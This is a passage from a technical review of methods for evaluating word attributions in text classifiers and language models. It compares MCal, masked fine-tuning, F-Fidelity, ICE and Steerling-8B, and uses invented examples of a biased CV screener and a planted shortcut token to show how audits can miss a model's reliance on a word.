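Surprisingly, a linear correction with only a few parameters can outperform fine-tuning the whole network. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from using a separate corrector for each removal rate, while the fine-tuned model has to handle all rates at once. A single corrector for all rates typically did worse than fine-tuning. With longer training on tabular data, fine-tuning sometimes did better. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that a linear correction is better in general.

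The evidence for better explanations comes almost entirely from images:

| Claim | Evidence from text | Evidence from images |
|---|---|---|
| Less missingness bias | MedQA and MedMCQA | Three medical datasets |
| No loss of accuracy | MedQA | Brain scans |
| Better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP | None | Brain scans |
| More sensible attributions | Selected MedQA questions | Selected brain scans |

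Sridhar and colleagues gave the selected MedQA questions to GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through an online service. For one question, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a hallmark of poisoning by one of the drugs in the answer options, and lowered the score of "suprapubic", which only gives a location. They say medical experts and further faithfulness tests would have to confirm the improvement.

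Even for images, the improvement in sufficiency is weak evidence that the features are ranked better. Sufficiency depends on the model's score when only the top-ranked features are kept, and the corrector's training pushes that score towards the original prediction. It would do the same for randomly chosen features, so sufficiency could improve even if the ranking did not. Comparing the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest with random sets, before and after the correction, would separate the corrector's effect from any improvement in ranking.

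The correction also reduced the drop when the top features were removed. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but a smaller drop also means lower comprehensiveness, which counts against an explanation.

### Can the correction hide real reliance?

MCal learns to restore the model's original prediction even when the words that determined it have been removed. If a model rejects CVs because of one word, removing that word should change its decision, and a corrector that reverses the change would hide the model's reliance on that word.

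The corrector receives only the logits, which limits this danger because it can't identify which word is missing. If removing "women's" changes the logits and removing "and" doesn't, the corrected scores will normally still differ. But the difference can become very small, as an extreme invented example shows.

Suppose a classifier rejects every CV that contains "women's" and accepts all others. The auditor fits a corrector on 1,000 CVs, 900 of which contain the word, and removes a random half of the words from each. The word survives in 450 CVs, and the classifier rejects those. It accepts the other 550, but 450 of them were rejections originally. The corrector therefore learns that a CV with the logits of an acceptance was a rejection 82 per cent of the time:

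| Probability of rejection | Word present | Word removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Corrected | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

LIME removes about half the words from each altered text, so its weight for "women's" would be roughly the difference in the last column. An auditor who flags weights of 0.20 or more would flag only the uncorrected classifier. That classifier had no missingness bias, since it responded correctly to the loss of the word, yet the measured bias would fall from 0.63 to 0.11 and the correction would appear to have worked.

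Balancing the sample reduces this problem. If only 500 of the 1,000 CVs contain the word, the corrected probability without it is 0.33 and the difference is 0.67. Multiple-choice exams are less prone to the problem for the same reason. If the model picks the four letters about equally often, a corrector with no useful input will return 0.25 for each, which is a reasonable neutral value.

Occlusion on long texts largely avoids the problem, because removing one word from a 300-word CV is closest to a removal rate of zero, and the corrector for that rate has nothing to correct.

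Sridhar and colleagues' experiments don't show how often real audits would be affected. An auditor could test a particular model by planting a shortcut, as Bastings and colleagues did, and checking whether LIME still ranks it first after the correction. They could also fit the corrector on texts with only the words people judge irrelevant removed. The original prediction is then a fair target, although people may misjudge which words the model uses.

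### A language model trained with masks throughout

Masked fine-tuning relies on a mask token the model was already trained with, so it doesn't transfer directly to autoregressive models. Madsen and colleagues suggest masking random tokens in the input and keeping the next-token objective unchanged. They also mention using the prompt to tell an instruction-following model that a marker stands for redacted text.

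Guide Labs avoided the problem in Steerling-8B, its model with 8 billion parameters, by training with masks from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) describes it as a diffusion language model. Training divides a text into blocks, draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each block, masks tokens at that rate, and has the model restore them. The model can use words on both sides of a gap within the same block, but from other blocks it uses only earlier text. It can therefore practise completing a block while words are missing from the blocks before it.

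The developers claim that the mask token has become a learned baseline, because to the model it represents a position about which nothing is known. They calculate word scores using integrated gradients from the mask token's embedding to the real word's embedding.

The claim is plausible for the mask token itself, which appeared constantly in training, but less convincing for the path between the endpoints. The developers describe this path as "a path of states the model was trained on", but training replaces whole tokens, so it never included a vector halfway between the mask and "good". Occlusion with the mask token would fit their argument better, since it uses only the kinds of input the model was trained on.

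With a learned baseline, the score compares the real word with what the rest of the text implies, because the model has learned to treat a mask as a gap to fill from context. In "a good stepping stone", "stepping" may therefore score near zero when masked, as it does when BERT supplies the replacements.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* mainly tests features of Steerling-8B other than its word scores. The model routes its predictions through named concepts, and the four interpretability measures assess, for example, whether it detects the right concepts and how much of each prediction they explain. The word scores appear as an illustration for a passage of output. The tests therefore don't show whether using the mask token reveals known shortcuts more reliably than padding or deletion would.

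The developers show that such a model can be useful. Its average benchmark performance was within roughly 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This does not immediately help most audits, because the model under audit is usually an autoregressive one that has already been trained.

### Which model does the audit describe?

Basu and Chakraborty object to adapting a model for an audit. In their view, F-Fidelity measures whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, but an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model as deployed. Their own test, ICE, does not change the model and takes minutes, whereas fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset.

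A planted token shows why the objection matters. Suppose a deployed sentiment classifier gives any review containing "#1" a score of 0.95 and any containing "#0" a score of 0.05. The auditor fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked reviews. When a mask covers the token, the copy has to learn from the adjectives instead. For a positive review with "#1", the copy might score 0.95 with the token visible and 0.90 with it masked. The token's attribution is then only +0.05, so the auditor clears the deployed classifier, even though its score would fall by 0.90 if "#1" became "#0".

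The reply is that the deployed model's outputs on strange inputs aren't good evidence either. Basu and Chakraborty say that every intervention, including their own, creates inputs the model was not trained on. A score of 0.50 on the masked review would be the deployed classifier's real output, but on Hase and colleagues' argument, it may depend more on the model's design and random starting weights than on anything the model learned about reviews. A different random start might have produced 0.90, changing the audit's conclusion without any change in how the classifier treats real reviews.

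Hase and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they also regard a model with different training as a different model. They therefore criticise an earlier proposal to train a separate model just for evaluating explanations, because results from that model may not hold for the one that does the task. Like Madsen and colleagues, they propose deploying the adapted model, so that auditors and users work with the same one.

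| Remedy | What changes | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new model for each method and removal level | The retrained models |
| Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning | The model, before release | The deployed model, if the adapted version is released |
| F-Fidelity | A copy of the model | The copy |
| MCal | The outputs for altered inputs | The deployed model combined with a corrector |
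| ICE | Only the text | The deployed model's response to unusual text |

Releasing the adapted model resolves the dispute for developers who plan the audit in advance, but some attributions are still hard to interpret. If the copy with the planted token went into use, its +0.05 would be correct, because the copy can make its prediction without the token. However, the copy might still follow the token when it contradicts the review, and masking the token would not reveal this.

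An outside auditor usually has to work with a model that is already in use. A fine-tuned copy is informative about that model only if it works the same way, and equal accuracy doesn't establish that. The two networks in Frye and colleagues' census experiment made nearly the same predictions but used the entry for sex differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also cites research in which models with indistinguishable accuracy had contradictory attributions.

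A better check uses edits that are natural for both the original model and its fine-tuned copy, such as swapping one name for another or "#1" for "#0". If these edits change both models' scores by similar amounts, the copy's attributions are a more credible guide to the original. If not, the auditor has evidence that fine-tuning altered the behaviour under investigation.

Many commercial models only accept text through an online service, so an auditor can't retrain them or fine-tune a faithful copy. MCal still works if the service returns logits for the possible labels, but not if it returns only the chosen answer. The auditor can then change only the input text.
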